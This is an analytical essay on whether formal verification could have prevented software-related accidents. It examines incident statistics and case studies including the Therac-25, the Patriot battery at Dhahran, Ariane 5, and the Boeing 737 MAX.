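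A newer paper, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* by Lorraine Prokop of NASA, classifies 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly, 90% of them in aerospace. Two NASA teams spent two years collecting every case they could document. For each, they asked, among other things, whether extra code could have averted the problem and whether the mistake was a traditional programming error, such as a typing error or two processes interfering with each other.

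Extra code would have helped in 22 incidents (40%), and ten (18%) were traditional programming errors. The teams judged that nine incidents (16%) arose from something nobody could reasonably have known in advance. This group includes the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which seems generous. Those crashes account for 346 of the 403 deaths on the list. Programming errors account for 33 deaths, which is 8% of the total, or 58% of the 57 deaths that remain if the 737 MAX is left out.

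The 18% understates the share of implementation errors, because Prokop defined programming errors narrowly. For example, somebody reversed the sign of a number used by the Space Shuttle's engine controller, and the teams classified this as a data error, although the controller was almost certainly not doing what its specification required. The 40% has the opposite problem, because after an accident it is easy to think of a few lines of code that would have prevented it. Prokop acknowledges that these judgments are subjective and leaves root causes to later research. Those may be hard to establish. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight*, a review of more than two dozen mishaps, warns that it is sometimes difficult to attribute an accident unequivocally to software.

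### The incidents in *Out of Control*

The best-known figures from industry come from *Out of control* (2003), in which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examines incidents where control systems failed. HSE first published the analysis in 1995 and did not change it for this second edition, so all the incidents date from 1995 or earlier. A control system need not contain a computer, so the sample covers engineering failures in general.

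HSE gave each of 34 incidents one primary cause and sorted the causes by stage. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, a trade report, 44% of the primary causes lay in the specification. The table converts the published percentages into incidents and adds which formal methods might have dealt with each category. (Seven out of 34 is closer to 21% than to 20%, but the rounded shares would then add up to 101%.)

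| Stage of the primary cause | Incidents | Share | Could a proof of code against specification help? | Could formal analysis of requirements help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 15 | 44% | No | Yes |
| Changes after commissioning | 7 | 20% | Yes, if repeated after the change | Yes, if the change affected requirements |
| Design and implementation | 5 | 15% | Yes | No |
| Operation and maintenance | 5 | 15% | No | No |
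| Installation and commissioning | 2 | 6% | No | No |

(Commissioning is the work of putting a finished system into service.)

A proof of code against its specification could have addressed the five design and implementation incidents and, at most, the seven that followed later changes, for a total of 12 of the 34 (35%). Formal analysis of requirements could have addressed the 15 specification incidents and perhaps the same seven that followed changes, for a total of 22 (65%). Together, the two methods could have addressed 27 incidents (79%), counting those seven once. The other seven incidents (21%) had primary causes that neither method could address.

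These percentages are upper limits on what formal methods would have prevented. Some of the design and implementation incidents may have involved wiring or valves, which a proof about a program does not cover. Even where the fault was in a program, engineers would have had to choose the right property to prove. They would also have had to repeat the proof after each change, but the FDA's recall data suggest that manufacturers often did not even test their changes properly. Analysing requirements finds only certain kinds of mistake.

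The benefit of formal methods over ordinary engineering is even smaller. FMLink reports that straightforward precautions could have prevented the incidents. If a careful review would have found an error anyway, finding it with a formal method prevents no additional accidents.

These limits, however, apply to primary causes, and a count that included secondary causes could give formal methods a larger role. Accidents usually have several causes, and removing any one of them may be enough to prevent the accident. An incident that HSE attributed to poor maintenance might also have involved a programming error, and correcting that error might have prevented the incident.

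The sample of 34 incidents cannot support precise estimates. Even if it were random, the 44% figure would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. It was probably not random, because HSE's main purpose was to make engineers aware of such failures, and cases with a clear lesson suit that purpose best.

The accident reports in Yang's thesis cite specification errors as a cause more often than implementation errors, which offers some support from a separate source. Gleirscher and Nyokabi surveyed 124 safety practitioners about their opinions of methods, standards and working conditions. They did not count the causes of accidents, so the survey does not independently confirm Yang's finding.

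Only a few of the accident reports suggested that poor maintenance or later modification had made a system less safe, whereas changes after commissioning are the second-largest category in HSE's sample. HSE's figure is probably the better guide, because the accident reports contained so little detail about causes.

### Finding mistakes in the specification

Advocates of formal methods can fairly answer the 44% by pointing out that these methods can be used before anyone writes code. Engineers who have to state a requirement in exact language may notice that it is ambiguous or contradicts another one. Gleirscher and colleagues count clearer requirements and the early detection of design errors among the strengths of formal methods. Lutz also recommended writing formal specifications in addition to those in ordinary language. Among the functional faults she studied, those that affected safety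 were more than twice as likely as the rest to involve a vague or disorganised specification.

A hypothetical example shows how this works. A factory has a water supply for fighting fires and a backup supply behind a valve. Let p be the measured pressure of the main supply, in bar. The engineers write three rules:

1. If p is below 3, open the backup valve.
2. If p is above 5, close the backup valve.
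3. If the maintenance switch is on, keep the backup valve closed.

These look reasonable, but they contain two mistakes that a tool can find automatically. Let m mean that the maintenance switch is on. For the rules to cover every situation, at least one of them must always apply:

(p < 3) ∨ (p > 5) ∨ m

This is false when the pressure is 4 and the switch is off, so the rules do not specify what the valve should do. For the rules to be consistent, the first and third must never apply together, because they give opposite commands:

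¬( p < 3 ∧ m )

This is false when the pressure is 2 and the switch is on. If a fire broke out during maintenance, the result would depend on which rule the programmer happened to put first. Engineers can find this conflict by analysing the requirements before any code is written, but they might never have found it by proving the code. They still have to decide which rule should take priority, because the tool cannot.

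Engineers can look for other gaps without a tool. In *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues ask whether the specification covers values outside the expected range and what the software should do if an expected input never arrives. In the example, asking the second question would reveal that nobody had considered a broken pressure sensor.

But a specification can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the world. *Chapter 33. Control*, from Trevor Kletz's casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a water supply with an alarm that sounded when the pressure fell, so that people could switch to another source. When somebody closed off the supply by mistake, water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, and the alarm didn't sound. The alarm met its specification, which was to detect low pressure, but the designers wanted it to sound whenever water was unavailable.

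They had relied on a premise that can be written as

Unavailable(t) → p(t) < 3

with 3 bar standing in for the real alarm setting. The premise was false. If the designers had included it in a formal model, a tool could have proved that the alarm always sounds when there is no water. The reasoning would have been valid and the conclusion wrong. Practitioners seem to know this danger, since Gleirscher and colleagues report that they consider formal methods prone to invalid abstractions, meaning models that leave out or misrepresent something important.

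Some missing requirements are also hard to imagine beforehand. In 2007, F-22 fighters on their first overseas deployment lost navigation and communications when they crossed the international date line. Prokop asks whether someone should have written a requirement that the software's calculations account for the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the error. A formal analysis could also have found it, but only if the model included what changes at the date line, and engineers who thought to include that would already have been close to finding the error.

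This is why Lutz did not rely on formal specification alone, but also advised engineers to identify hazards early, encourage informal communication between teams, and require software to check its inputs and handle unexpected conditions. Someone who operated the water supply might have told the engineers that a closed pipe can stay under pressure.

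## Accidents traced to errors in program code

Investigators have traced a few accidents to specific program instructions. Three of these are often cited in arguments for formal verification: the Therac-25 radiation overdoses of 1985 to 1987, the failure of a Patriot air-defence battery in 1991 and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. They ought to be the best evidence that proof prevents accidents, because few people doubt that software contributed to them.

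The claim that a proof *could* have found an error is mostly about mathematics. It is true if the program violated a property that someone can state exactly, and if a method of the time could check that property. The claim that a project using proof *would* have found the error is also about people. The engineers would have had to:

- choose the right property before the accident;
- rely only on premises that still held on the day of the accident;
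- prove the version of the program that was in use;
- act on the result if the proof failed.

Even then, the proof would have prevented the harm only if nothing else would have caused it. If a fuse or a restart would also have prevented it, the accident is weak evidence that a proof was necessary.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment at a target, and a filter then evened out and greatly weakened the radiation. For electron treatment, magnets spread the weaker beam. The target, filter and magnets sat on a turntable that the computer rotated. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in any other position than the one for X-rays, the patient could receive roughly a hundred times the intended dose. The safety property is therefore

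∀t ( Strong(t) → XrayPosition(t) )

or, in words, whenever the strong beam is on, the turntable is in the X-ray position.

The program violated this property in two ways. In Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986, the cause was a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which tasks running at the same time happen to finish. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the sequence from the manufacturer's description:

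1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, although the patient needed electrons, and moved the cursor to the bottom of the screen.
2. The data-entry routine read the "x", chose the settings for the strong beam and began to adjust a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, typed "e" for electrons and returned to the bottom, all within the eight seconds.
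4. The routine should have looked for such changes while it waited. But it looked only while a certain flag was set, and it cleared the flag after the first of several short waits, so it missed the correction.
5. A separate task read the corrected entry and turned the turntable to the position for electrons.
6. The data-entry routine then checked whether the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen. It had, so the program moved on towards treatment.

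The beam now had the settings for X-rays, but the turntable was in the position for electrons. The program apparently did not check that the two matched. The first patient in Tyler should have received 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the hospital's manuals did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the radiation had overwhelmed the instruments that measured it. The operator pressed a key to continue. Three weeks later the same thing happened to another patient, and both men died.

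A counter overflow caused the accident in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The turntable had a third position, in which a mirror directed a light at the patient to help the operator aim. While the machine was getting ready, the program repeated a test routine several hundred times, adding one to a variable each time. The program checked the turntable's position only if the variable was not zero. But the variable occupied a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, and adding one to 255 gives 0, so the program skipped the check on every 256th repetition. The operator pressed the "set" button at one of those moments, and the full beam came on with the mirror in its path. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86. He already had terminal cancer, and he died in April from complications related to the overdose.

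A proof could have found the overflow. For the check to take place every time, n must never be zero after a repetition. A proof would try to show that if n is not zero, it is still not zero after the program adds one:

n ≠ 0 → (n + 1) mod 256 ≠ 0

This is false for n = 255, so the attempted proof fails at the value that caused the accident. But the result depends on the model. An engineer who treated n as an ordinary whole number, which grows without limit, would have proved that it never returns to zero. That proof would have been valid for the model, but it would not have applied to the machine, where n returns to zero after 255.

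Andrés (2011), in *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*, goes further and writes that investigations have shown that model checking would have revealed the Therac-25's defects, but he names none of them. He also reports six deaths. Leveson and Turner connect three deaths with the overdoses, one more than MacKenzie counted. Andrés dates the invention of model checking to the beginning of the 1980s. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had carried over parts of the program from an older machine around 1976 and was selling the Therac-25 by late 1982. A method that could have found the errors therefore existed before the accidents, but barely, if at all, before the program was written.

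It is much less likely that AECL would have used formal verification. One person wrote the program over several years, and an FDA reviewer later noted that it appeared to lack software specifications and a test plan. AECL knew that the computer might select the wrong energy. Its 1983 safety analysis put the probability at one in 100 billion, but left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. Because AECL assumed its program was correct, it had no reason to pay for a proof.

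After the accidents, AECL hired an outside consultant to inspect the most dangerous parts of the code. The consultant found no execution path that would make the scanning and energy selection functions fail, but could not be highly confident in them because the code was complex, it used many variables, and there was too little time to inspect it. AECL therefore added hardware interlocks. Since an expert who knew about the overdoses could not vouch for the code, proving it correct as written would have been very hard. The engineers would probably have had to rewrite it first, and a simpler program might have avoided the errors even without a proof.

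The Therac-20, an earlier model, contained the same editing error as the Therac-25, but independent circuits prevented the beam from coming on. At the University of Chicago, a physicist noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started using it, because they edited their entries in unusual ways, but nobody was hurt. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of these safeguards in the Therac-25 because the computer could do the monitoring.

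AECL also missed several warnings. The physicist at the hospital in Marietta, Georgia, where the first known overdose took place in June 1985, said he asked the company whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and that its engineers told him it could not. After the second overdose, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL could not reproduce the failure but suspected a faulty switch. It replaced the switch arrangement and claimed to have made the machine safer by a factor of at least 100,000. In November 1985 the Canadian regulator asked for an independent device to verify the turntable's position. AECL did not install one, and four of the six overdoses came after the request. The device alone might not have helped in Tyler, where the turntable was in the right position for the treatment shown on the screen. When the hospital in Yakima reported an unexplained burn early in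 1986, the company answered that no malfunction could have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any one bug, because in complex software "there will always be another bug". After the Tyler accidents, AECL first told hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor up. This addressed the editing error but not the counter error, which injured a patient nine months later. Nobody knows which errors, if any, caused the first three overdoses. Leveson and Turner nevertheless list formal analysis, along with extensive testing, among the basic practices that AECL seems to have neglected.

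This makes it hard to judge whether formal verification would have prevented the accidents. A company that proved its programs correct in 1982 would have been more careful than AECL in other ways too. It would probably have kept the interlocks and investigated the phone call from Georgia, so we could not tell how many patients the proof itself had saved.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran, killing 28 American soldiers and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounding 97 people. The Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire. The General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

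When the Patriot's radar detected a possible missile, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then ignored everything outside the *range gate*, a small area around that point. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system continued to track it.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second since somebody had switched the system on. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, just as one third does in decimal, and the computer kept only the first 23 after the point. The stored number was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The loss per tick was

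0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, which is 3.6 million ticks, so the total was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The General Accounting Office calculated how far the error moved the range gate:

| Hours running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
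| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile flying at 2,000 metres a second. At the speed given elsewhere in the document, about 3,750 miles an hour, the last shift would be about 575 metres. The discrepancy makes no practical difference, because the Patriot lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by half, which happened after about 20 hours.

In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the computer scientist Robert Skeel noticed a puzzle in the arithmetic. To track a missile, the program needs only the time between two radar pulses. If it shortens both pulse times in the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. For pulses one second apart, the interval would be wrong by a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about two millimetres.

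Skeel inquired further and learned that the errors no longer cancelled because programmers had improved the software. The Patriot's original targets were aircraft and cruise missiles. To cope with faster ballistic missiles, the programmers added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but they did not insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The program then subtracted a shortened time from an accurate one, which left the full error of a third of a second. Skeel does not say who told him this, and the General Accounting Office does not mention it.

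A proof could certainly have found the problem. Suppose the specification says that the interval between two pulses may be wrong by at most 0.0687 seconds, the error at which the system lost a Scud. If T is the number of seconds since the system started, the property holds only when

T × 2⁻²⁰ ≤ 0.0687

which means that T can be at most about 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. Without a limit on T, the proof fails.

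But engineers would have had a good reason to include a limit. The Army had designed the Patriot to move often and to run for only a few hours in one place. With that premise the proof succeeds, and the battery at Dhahran would have run a program that somebody had proved correct for its intended use. Ladkin (2015), in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*, points out that the official account does not say whether the requirements contained any limit on running time. A proof would at least have forced someone to write it down. Ladkin also argues that the program contained two mistakes, converting the time badly and relying on the time since start-up at all, and that correcting either would have been enough. (He assumes that the battery fired a missile that missed, which does not affect this argument.)

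The limit would have been valuable, because the people in charge had the data to work it out and did not. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli users had reported that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. Since the shift grows in proportion to time, it would reach 50% after

8 × 50 / 20 = 20 hours

On 21 February Army officials warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The Army had released corrected software on 16 February, but it took ten days to reach Dhahran.

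A specific restart interval might still not have saved the soldiers. Staff at the California control centre that lost contact with its aircraft in 2004 were under orders to restart the system every 30 days, but they missed a restart. Andrés describes the timer responsible as a 32-bit number that decreased by one every millisecond, so it reached zero after about 50 days, almost three weeks after the restart was due.

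A project using proof probably would not have caught the missing calls to the new routine either. The Army modified the software six times during the conflict, and engineers would have had to repeat the proof each time while Scud attacks continued. A programmer could have found the omission faster by searching the code for every place that converted the time. Finally, Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit the missiles they tracked. If those doubts were justified, some or all of the 28 might have died even if the program had been perfect.

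### The first flight of Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reports that the rocket veered off course after about 40 seconds, broke up and exploded. It carried no people, and nobody died.

Two computers, one of them a backup, measured the rocket's position and movement. Both ran software from the rocket's predecessor, Ariane 4. Part of this software aligned the instruments before launch and served no purpose afterwards. Ariane 4's engineers had let it keep running for a while after the flight phase began, because restarting the alignment after an interrupted countdown could take hours.

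During those seconds, the software calculated a quantity called horizontal bias (BH), which is related to the rocket's sideways speed. It stored BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format for very large and very small values, and then converted it to a 16-bit whole number. Sixteen bits can represent only the values from −32,768 to 32,767, so the conversion is safe only if

−32,768 ≤ BH ≤ 32,767

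Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the variable BH (horizontal bias) exceeded its upper limit. The processor reported an error, and the software recorded the failure and shut the computer down, as its specification required. The backup computer ran the same program on the same input, so it shut down too, and the rocket lost its guidance.

The engineers had identified seven variables whose conversion might fail and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because the processor was supposed to use at most 80% of its capacity, and because they believed that those values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This was true of BH on Ariane 4's flight path. The Board found no evidence that anybody had checked it for Ariane 5's, and the companies involved had agreed to leave the new flight path out of the requirements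 for the guidance computers.

This makes the loss an awkward example of an error in program code. Several companies had approved the unprotected conversion, and the specification required the shutdown. The Board criticised the specification's underlying assumption that software should be "considered correct until it is shown to be at fault", which meant that any error must come from broken hardware and a backup would solve it. By the definitions used for implementation and specification errors, most of what went wrong was a specification error.

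Several ordinary measures would have saved the rocket. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* include switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best available data, and testing the complete system with realistic inputs. Such a test would almost certainly have revealed the failure, since simulations after the accident reproduced it using the actual flight path.

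### The dispute over contracts

The programming researchers Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer proposed a different remedy in *Design by Contract* (1997). They argued that the real mistake was to reuse a piece of software without a precise statement of what it required. They recommended giving every routine a contract that states the conditions its input must satisfy and what the routine guarantees in return. Meyer had designed a programming language, Eiffel, in which programmers write contracts as part of the code.

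A contract on the conversion would have stated that BH must not exceed a certain maximum. Jézéquel and Meyer thought this would probably have prevented the loss. The computer could have checked the condition during tests. More importantly, they thought, any competent quality team would have compared each contract with the way Ariane 5 used the routine and noticed the conflict at once. They conceded that the computer would probably not have checked contracts during the flight, because checking takes processing time.

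Ken Garlington, who developed flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, disagreed. Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract*, broke the argument about reviewers into the steps it requires:

1. The programmers would have written the condition, and written it correctly.
2. The reviewers would have had the expertise to judge it.
3. They would have read the code and not just the accompanying documents.
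4. They would have checked this condition thoroughly, among a great many others.
5. They would have had the information they needed.

Garlington supported the first step with the contract that Jézéquel and Meyer had published, which would not have caught the failure even though both were experts who knew exactly what had gone wrong. The contract took a whole number as its input, but the failure occurred while the computer was converting a floating-point number into a whole one, before it would have reached the check. The contract also had no lower limit, although a large negative number would have caused the same failure.

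The fifth step is the weakest. The specification for the guidance computers did not include Ariane 5's flight path, so a reviewer could have read a perfect contract without knowing that BH would break it. Even if the steps were independent and each had an 80% chance of success, all five would have succeeded only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Garlington thought that tests with contracts would have failed for a similar reason. The engineers never ran the guidance software with the new flight path, so no condition would have been violated. If they had, the computer would have shut down and revealed the error even without a contract. Checking the condition in flight would have achieved little by itself, because a violated contract also produces an error, and the specification required the computer to shut down after any error.

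Jézéquel later replied that his and Meyer's article had been "much less ambitious" than Garlington took it to be. In a newsgroup post, *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel* (2000), Meyer wrote that using Eiffel would not by itself have avoided the error, and stressed the culture of writing contracts that surrounds the language. This position is more plausible than the original claim but harder to test, because a different culture could have changed many decisions at once.

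Garlington's critique concerns contracts that people review, and some of it does not apply to formal verification. A verification tool can generate the range condition for every conversion automatically, so nobody has to remember to write it. The tool also checks every condition in the same way, however many there are, and it analyses the code itself rather than the documents. This removes the third and fourth steps and most of the first. Without information about BH, the tool would have reported that it could not prove the conversion safe.

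However, the engineers already knew that. They had put the conversion on their list of seven and accepted it because of an argument about the flight path. If a proof tool had required a premise, they would presumably have supplied the same argument, and the proof would have succeeded and been correct for Ariane 4. A proof could therefore have found the error only if the project had reversed its decision to leave out the new flight path and entered that path in the proof tool.

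Gérard Le Lann, of the French research institute INRIA, disagreed with both sides about the cause. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) treats the loss as a case study in system engineering. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) argues that the causes were a failure to capture the requirements of the whole rocket and its environment, and mistakes in designing and sizing the on-board computing system, rather than errors in specifying or designing the software. The sizing mistakes presumably include reserving 16 bits for BH. *The Ariane 5 Failure*, from Ladkin's research group, calls this argument compelling.

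Le Lann's diagnosis fits the Board's findings better than the contract argument does, because it begins with the missing flight path. He recommended proof-based system engineering, which applies proof to the design of the whole system, including its assumptions about its surroundings. A team that followed this method faithfully would have had to write down how fast Ariane 5 gains sideways speed, and the proof would then have failed because of the 16-bit limit. Garlington's objection still applies, though less strongly, because the companies that agreed to leave out the flight path would have had to agree to include it.

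## Accidents in which the software did what it was specified to do

Nobody was hurt when Ariane 5's guidance computers shut down as their specification required. Software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners also behaved as its designers intended before the aircraft crashed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 on board.

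### How MCAS pushed the nose down

The 737 MAX is an update of an older model, the 737 NG. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, meaning that it loses lift. Boeing countered the tendency with a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original version in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

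1. MCAS could act only when the autopilot was off and the wing flaps were fully retracted.
2. It used the angle of attack measured by one of the aircraft's two sensors.
3. If this reading exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface on the tail, to push the nose down. When the reading fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If they did so and the reading was still too high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

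A repair shop had miscalibrated the left sensor, so it read about 20° higher than the right one throughout the Lion Air flight. Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds, and it did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain reversed the movement each time until he handed control to the first officer, who corrected too little.

Corrections that are each slightly too small can add up to a disaster. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, for a total of roughly 2.5 degrees per activation. If a pilot reversed only 2 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be about 5 degrees out of position after ten activations. Eventually, the pilot would be unable to overcome the force on the aircraft by pulling on the control column.

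A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, turned the trim wheel by hand and landed safely. But they did not record in the log that the stall warning had been active continuously or that they had used the emergency procedure, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

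Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and rated this hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". For this rating, it assumed that pilots would easily notice the stabiliser moving, hold the nose up with the control column and use the switches to correct the stabiliser. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing also followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer.

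Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it, but it did not simulate a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the false reading also triggered the stick shaker, a stall warning that shakes the control column, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The test pilots did not have to deal with these warnings while diagnosing the stabiliser's movement. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It compared the crews' difficulties with those on Air France Flight 447, where a series of failure messages did not help the crew to identify the problem.

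The hazard rating determined how much protection MCAS needed. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash lists nine contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. They include the sensor repair, missing log entries, poor coordination between the pilots, and Boeing's incorrect assumptions about pilots, which led to the conclusion that a single sensor was acceptable. The single-sensor design met all certification requirements. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the likelihood of losing control of the aircraft was not adequately considered during design and certification.

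The majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also criticised the certification rules. They argued in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that two crashes of "a compliant airplane" in less than five months showed that the regulatory system was flawed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, similarly found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the approval process for modified aircraft did not require manufacturers to analyse every interaction across the whole aircraft. Boeing had first designed MCAS for high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive. Boeing reassessed the hazard after this change in 2016 but kept the same rating.

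The House report has a section headed "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements", which seems to contradict the claim that MCAS met its specification. Both can be true, because a program can follow the detailed rules its programmers were given and still violate the broader requirements from which engineers derived those rules. Proving that the code follows the detailed rules would not reveal this mistake, but trying to prove that the rules satisfy the broader requirements might.

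### Two properties that could have exposed the danger

MCAS should push the nose down only if the angle of attack really is too high. Let A(t) be the true angle and θ the threshold. The property is

∀t ( Down(t) → A(t) > θ )

As with the paper cutter, a proof about the program covers only the sensor's reading. Engineers could have proved the original design correct if they assumed that the sensor was right. Otherwise, they would have immediately found a counterexample, such as a true angle of attack of 5° and a reading of 25°. If the threshold were 12°, MCAS would then push down the nose of an aircraft that was nowhere near stalling.

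After the crashes, Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021) used formal analysis in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* to test whether one false sensor reading could make an otherwise safe aircraft unsafe. They found that it could in the original design. They then modelled Boeing's proposed fix, which compares both sensors, by having MCAS treat the angle as zero if the readings differ. They proved that a single bad sensor could no longer make the modelled aircraft unsafe.

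They left the flight dynamics, the pilots and the workings of MCAS itself abstract. This let them avoid having to prove that such an aircraft is stable, which was beyond existing methods. But it also meant they proved only that if the aircraft is safe with good sensors, it is safe with one bad sensor. Their model also requires the two sensor readings to be exactly equal. Real sensors always differ slightly, so a real design needs a tolerance, and the proof would have to cover errors that fall within it.

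A second property concerns repeated activation. Let D(t) be the total nose-down movement that the pilots have not reversed, and let L be the most they can overcome with the control column:

∀t ( D(t) ≤ L )

The original MCAS could activate any number of times, so this proof fails unless engineers assume that pilots sufficiently correct each activation. Boeing's redesign allows only one activation, which limits D(t) whatever the pilots do.

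Someone at Boeing would have had to choose these properties and reject the convenient premises. Doubting the sensor is easy, but the first counterexample would not have surprised Boeing, which had already listed unwanted activation as a hazard. Its engineers would presumably have replied that pilots correct the movement within seconds. The second proof succeeds with that premise, so Boeing would have had a valid proof that relied on a false assumption about pilots.

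Test pilots and human factors specialists were best placed to challenge the assumption, by trying the complete failure in a simulator. According to SABC News, Boeing staff did discuss the combined effects of the alerts in the cockpit but decided that no redesign was necessary. After the first crash, a Boeing review still found that presenting the scenario to regulators would not have led to a more serious hazard rating. So a formal analysis could have exposed the danger, but it is doubtful that Boeing would have acted on the result.

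*Software is infrastructure* (2025), which argues for formal verification, accepts that the problem was "not a coding error per se". It suggests that formal methods could have helped specify the redundancy, the failure modes and the pilots' interface if the safety culture had been stronger. That condition matters because a company with a stronger safety culture might have used both sensors without any formal analysis.

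### Whether these are software deaths

The two crashes killed 346 people, more than eleven times the 30 deaths that MacKenzie attributed to software errors. Adding them to his total of 1,100 gives 1,446. This is not an updated count, since it omits every other death after 1992, but it shows how much the classification matters.

| Classification of the 737 MAX deaths | Software share | Human-computer interaction share |
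|---|---|---|
| Software error, including errors in the specification | 26% | 70% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2% | 94% |

Someone could cite the first row to argue that software is deadly, or the second to argue that programmers rarely kill anyone. When assessing the case for formal verification, it is more useful to ask what a proof would have covered than to choose either label. If the code followed its detailed specification, proving that it did so would not have prevented any of the 346 deaths.

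### A target that moved to the sender

A much simpler requirement was missing from the specification of a handheld GPS receiver used to direct a 2001 air strike in Afghanistan. The National Research Council describes how an American soldier entered the target's coordinates, noticed that the battery was low, replaced it and pressed "Fire". The designers had programmed the receiver to set the coordinates to its own location whenever it restarted, so he sent his own position as the target. The strike reportedly killed three soldiers.

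For a device that tells people where they are, starting with its own position is sensible. It becomes dangerous when the same coordinates can direct a bomb. The council's committee thought that a hazard analysis should have revealed this, and that engineers could then easily have specified a safety property. The software should check that the target is more than some safe distance d away before it sends the coordinates:

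Send(t) → distance( Target(t), Own(t) ) > d

After the battery change the distance is zero, so an attempted proof fails for any d. Unlike the properties for MCAS, this one does not depend on how quickly a person reacts.

Even so, it would not prevent every similar accident, because a device that restarted with the coordinates of another friendly unit, far enough away, would pass the check. A stricter property would require the user to have entered the target since the last restart. Both properties are easy to check, by proof or by an ordinary test that includes changing the battery, but it was hard to realise that a battery change could matter.

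### Leveson's argument about interactions

Before the 737 MAX crashes, Nancy Leveson had argued that accidents like these would become more important. In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, she distinguishes accidents caused by a component failure from *system accidents*, which arise from interactions among components. In one example, a stall warning could come too late if an aircraft began to stall while its flaps were moving. Every component met its specification, but together they delayed the warning.

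Such accidents are more likely when a system is complex, with too many possible interactions for designers to anticipate them all, or tightly coupled, so that a disturbance in one part quickly affects others. Software makes it easier to build systems with both features because a programmer can add another connection with little effort, whereas mechanical linkages limit how many parts an engineer can connect.

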